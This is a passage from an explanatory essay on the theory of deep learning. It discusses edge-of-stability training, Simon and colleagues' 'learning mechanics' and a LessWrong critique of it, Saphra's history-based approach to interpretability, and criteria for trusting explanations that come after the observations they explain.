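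$$(1-\eta h)\,\theta$$

If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the number in brackets is below −1, and every step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is a curvature of 200. When researchers trained real networks on all their data at once, the largest curvature rose until it reached about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. Nobody had designed the networks to do this. Theorists later explained that overshooting pushes the parameters toward flatter regions, and their predictions of the path of training closely match experiments. The explanation is good even though it came after the observation, but it is incomplete, since nobody has a quantitative account of why the curvature rises in realistic networks. It also doesn't show which architecture a designer should use.

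The evidence from universal behavior is more doubtful. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used a common similarity score to compare the internal representations of 14 language models on 800 problems. Pairs of trained models averaged 0.61, while the same models with random weights averaged 0.86. Much of the similarity therefore comes from architecture rather than from training. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure used.

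Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of effort have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning's success is recent, that there is now much more to measure, and that other sciences also took decades. They accept that language models are far more complicated than anything theorists can solve, but argue that a theory of one piece, such as the learning rate, is useful without a theory of the whole. In response to people who care only about how a model behaves, they compare their project to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of behavior to psychology. They agree with those who say a theory of data is also needed. Some people expect AI systems to work out the theory first. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is useful already, that human experts will stay involved for some time, and that people overseeing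 AI will need explanations they can follow.

*Quick Paper Review*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, finds the last of these replies the weakest. Its main complaint is that the paper makes a better case that some theory will exist than that the theory will be broad or useful. Most work in the area explains facts people already knew. The reviewer treats muP as the notable exception, but adds that one could find such rules by experiment or with a toy model, and that engineers working on large language models had not found the academic theory useful. Learning mechanics also isn't meant to recover the particular algorithm a network has learned, so the reviewer thinks it would not be a theory of deep learning as a whole.

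The point about scope is fair, and Simon and colleagues largely accept it by leaving mechanisms to their "biologists." The point about muP is less convincing. The rule can be derived from a network with one hidden layer, which counts in its favor because this is the kind of simple theorem Rahimi asked for. The engineers' reports also have to be weighed against the openly documented language models that use variants of muP. Explaining facts that were already known is a weakness only if theorists shaped the explanation to fit them.

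One commenter on the review argued instead that if sophisticated theories of learning still connect so poorly with language models, the important complexity is probably in the data. The reviewer replied that a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so the learner must matter too, and asked why a theory of data should be any more useful. Boix-Adsera's Gaussian control partly answers that question, because the structure of the data determined whether a particular design could work.

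### Explaining a mechanism by its history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks that researchers look for explanations in finished networks when they should look at training. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she compares this approach to biology before Darwin. Cuckoos trick other birds into raising their chicks, but Europeans believed for centuries that the host bird was honored to have a guest. Only the history of the cuckoo's behavior reveals the trick. Similarly, a structure in a trained network may be left over from early training and no longer useful.

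Her best example concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. She told Quanta Magazine, in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), that networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from forming, even though they look like exactly what a classifier needs. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, report that later work traced the neurons to an early stage of training. SwiGLU's open tail is a similar case. Trained models depended heavily on it, but small models trained without it did about as well. Saphra adds that switching off a neuron in a finished network can't show whether it serves its supposed function, because the neuron may interact with so many others that the damage has little to do with that function.

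The history of training can also support an explanation. In one kind of language model, an internal structure that follows the syntax of sentences appears suddenly, and the model gets better at difficult grammar right afterwards. Researchers changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement, which the order of events alone would not prove. Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions like this one, and that some simple claims about a network need no history.

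Few researchers work in this way so far. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most studies of mechanisms still treat the model as static, although public collections such as Pythia now include versions saved throughout training. Companies rarely release such versions of their own models. Comparing a trained model with its state at the start of training is often revealing alone. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that scores of how well machine-written descriptions match activity inside a network don't distinguish a trained Transformer from one with random weights. A description that fits an untrained network equally well is poor evidence of what the trained one has learned.

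Saphra's argument applies most directly to structures that training creates, such as attention sinks and induction heads. Researchers chose the residual connection and the gate, and the history of those choices is recorded in papers and abandoned experiments. Observing a network throughout training can still show what such a part does for the network and when, which a single measurement at the end can't.

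### When a later explanation earns belief

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that researchers ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or to get a system working. Biderman and colleagues have a similar test with three steps of increasing difficulty: predicting a property of a model before training ends, intervening when training goes wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces a desired property. They caution that success does not prove understanding. A researcher can predict a property by fitting a curve to old runs, and can design a procedure by searching through enough options.

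A prediction is most convincing when rival explanations would not have produced it, as with the step size that the theory of S4's memory gave for the delay task. Predictions that researchers can keep retesting until they succeed deserve less trust. Biderman and colleagues praise work on memorization in which researchers guessed beforehand that a model would memorize more of the text it saw late in training. The first experiments did not find this effect, but later ones with refined methods did. This may well be good science, but researchers who refine their methods only after a failure will almost always find support for their hypothesis eventually, so they need a reason for each refinement that does not depend on the result it gives.

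Interventions give stronger evidence for an explanation if they change the suspected cause and little else. A better design is the least reliable sign that the explanation behind it is correct. Batch normalization became one of the most successful components in the field, although Ioffe and Szegedy arrived at it through an explanation that later failed.

Boix-Adsera's account of feed-forward layers does fairly well by these standards. It came after mixtures of experts were already common, but it implied that their advantage would disappear on Gaussian inputs, and in experiments it did. The experiments also suggested a new design, in which the router that selects the experts uses two thin matrices instead of one large one. This restricts what the router can compute, yet the mixtures generally imitated the layers more closely, for unknown reasons. The broader claim that the hidden structure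 of ordinary layers explains why mixtures work so well is less well supported, because imitating a finished layer is a different task from training a model from scratch. Training full language models with both kinds of router would at least test the design.

Whether explanations will start to come first depends mostly on how easy trials are to run. Agents that run hundreds of experiments in a couple of days make it even easier to find a design without understanding it, and Biderman and colleagues worry that automated research will produce better models that fail in ways nobody can foresee. But the same agents could run the noise experiments and matched comparisons that people put off for years. Calculation will probably keep replacing trial and error for settings such as learning rates, where a mistake ruins an expensive run and a theory of averages is enough. The choice between two nearly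 equal components, such as SwiGLU and GEGLU, is much harder to derive from theory, and trying both will remain quicker.
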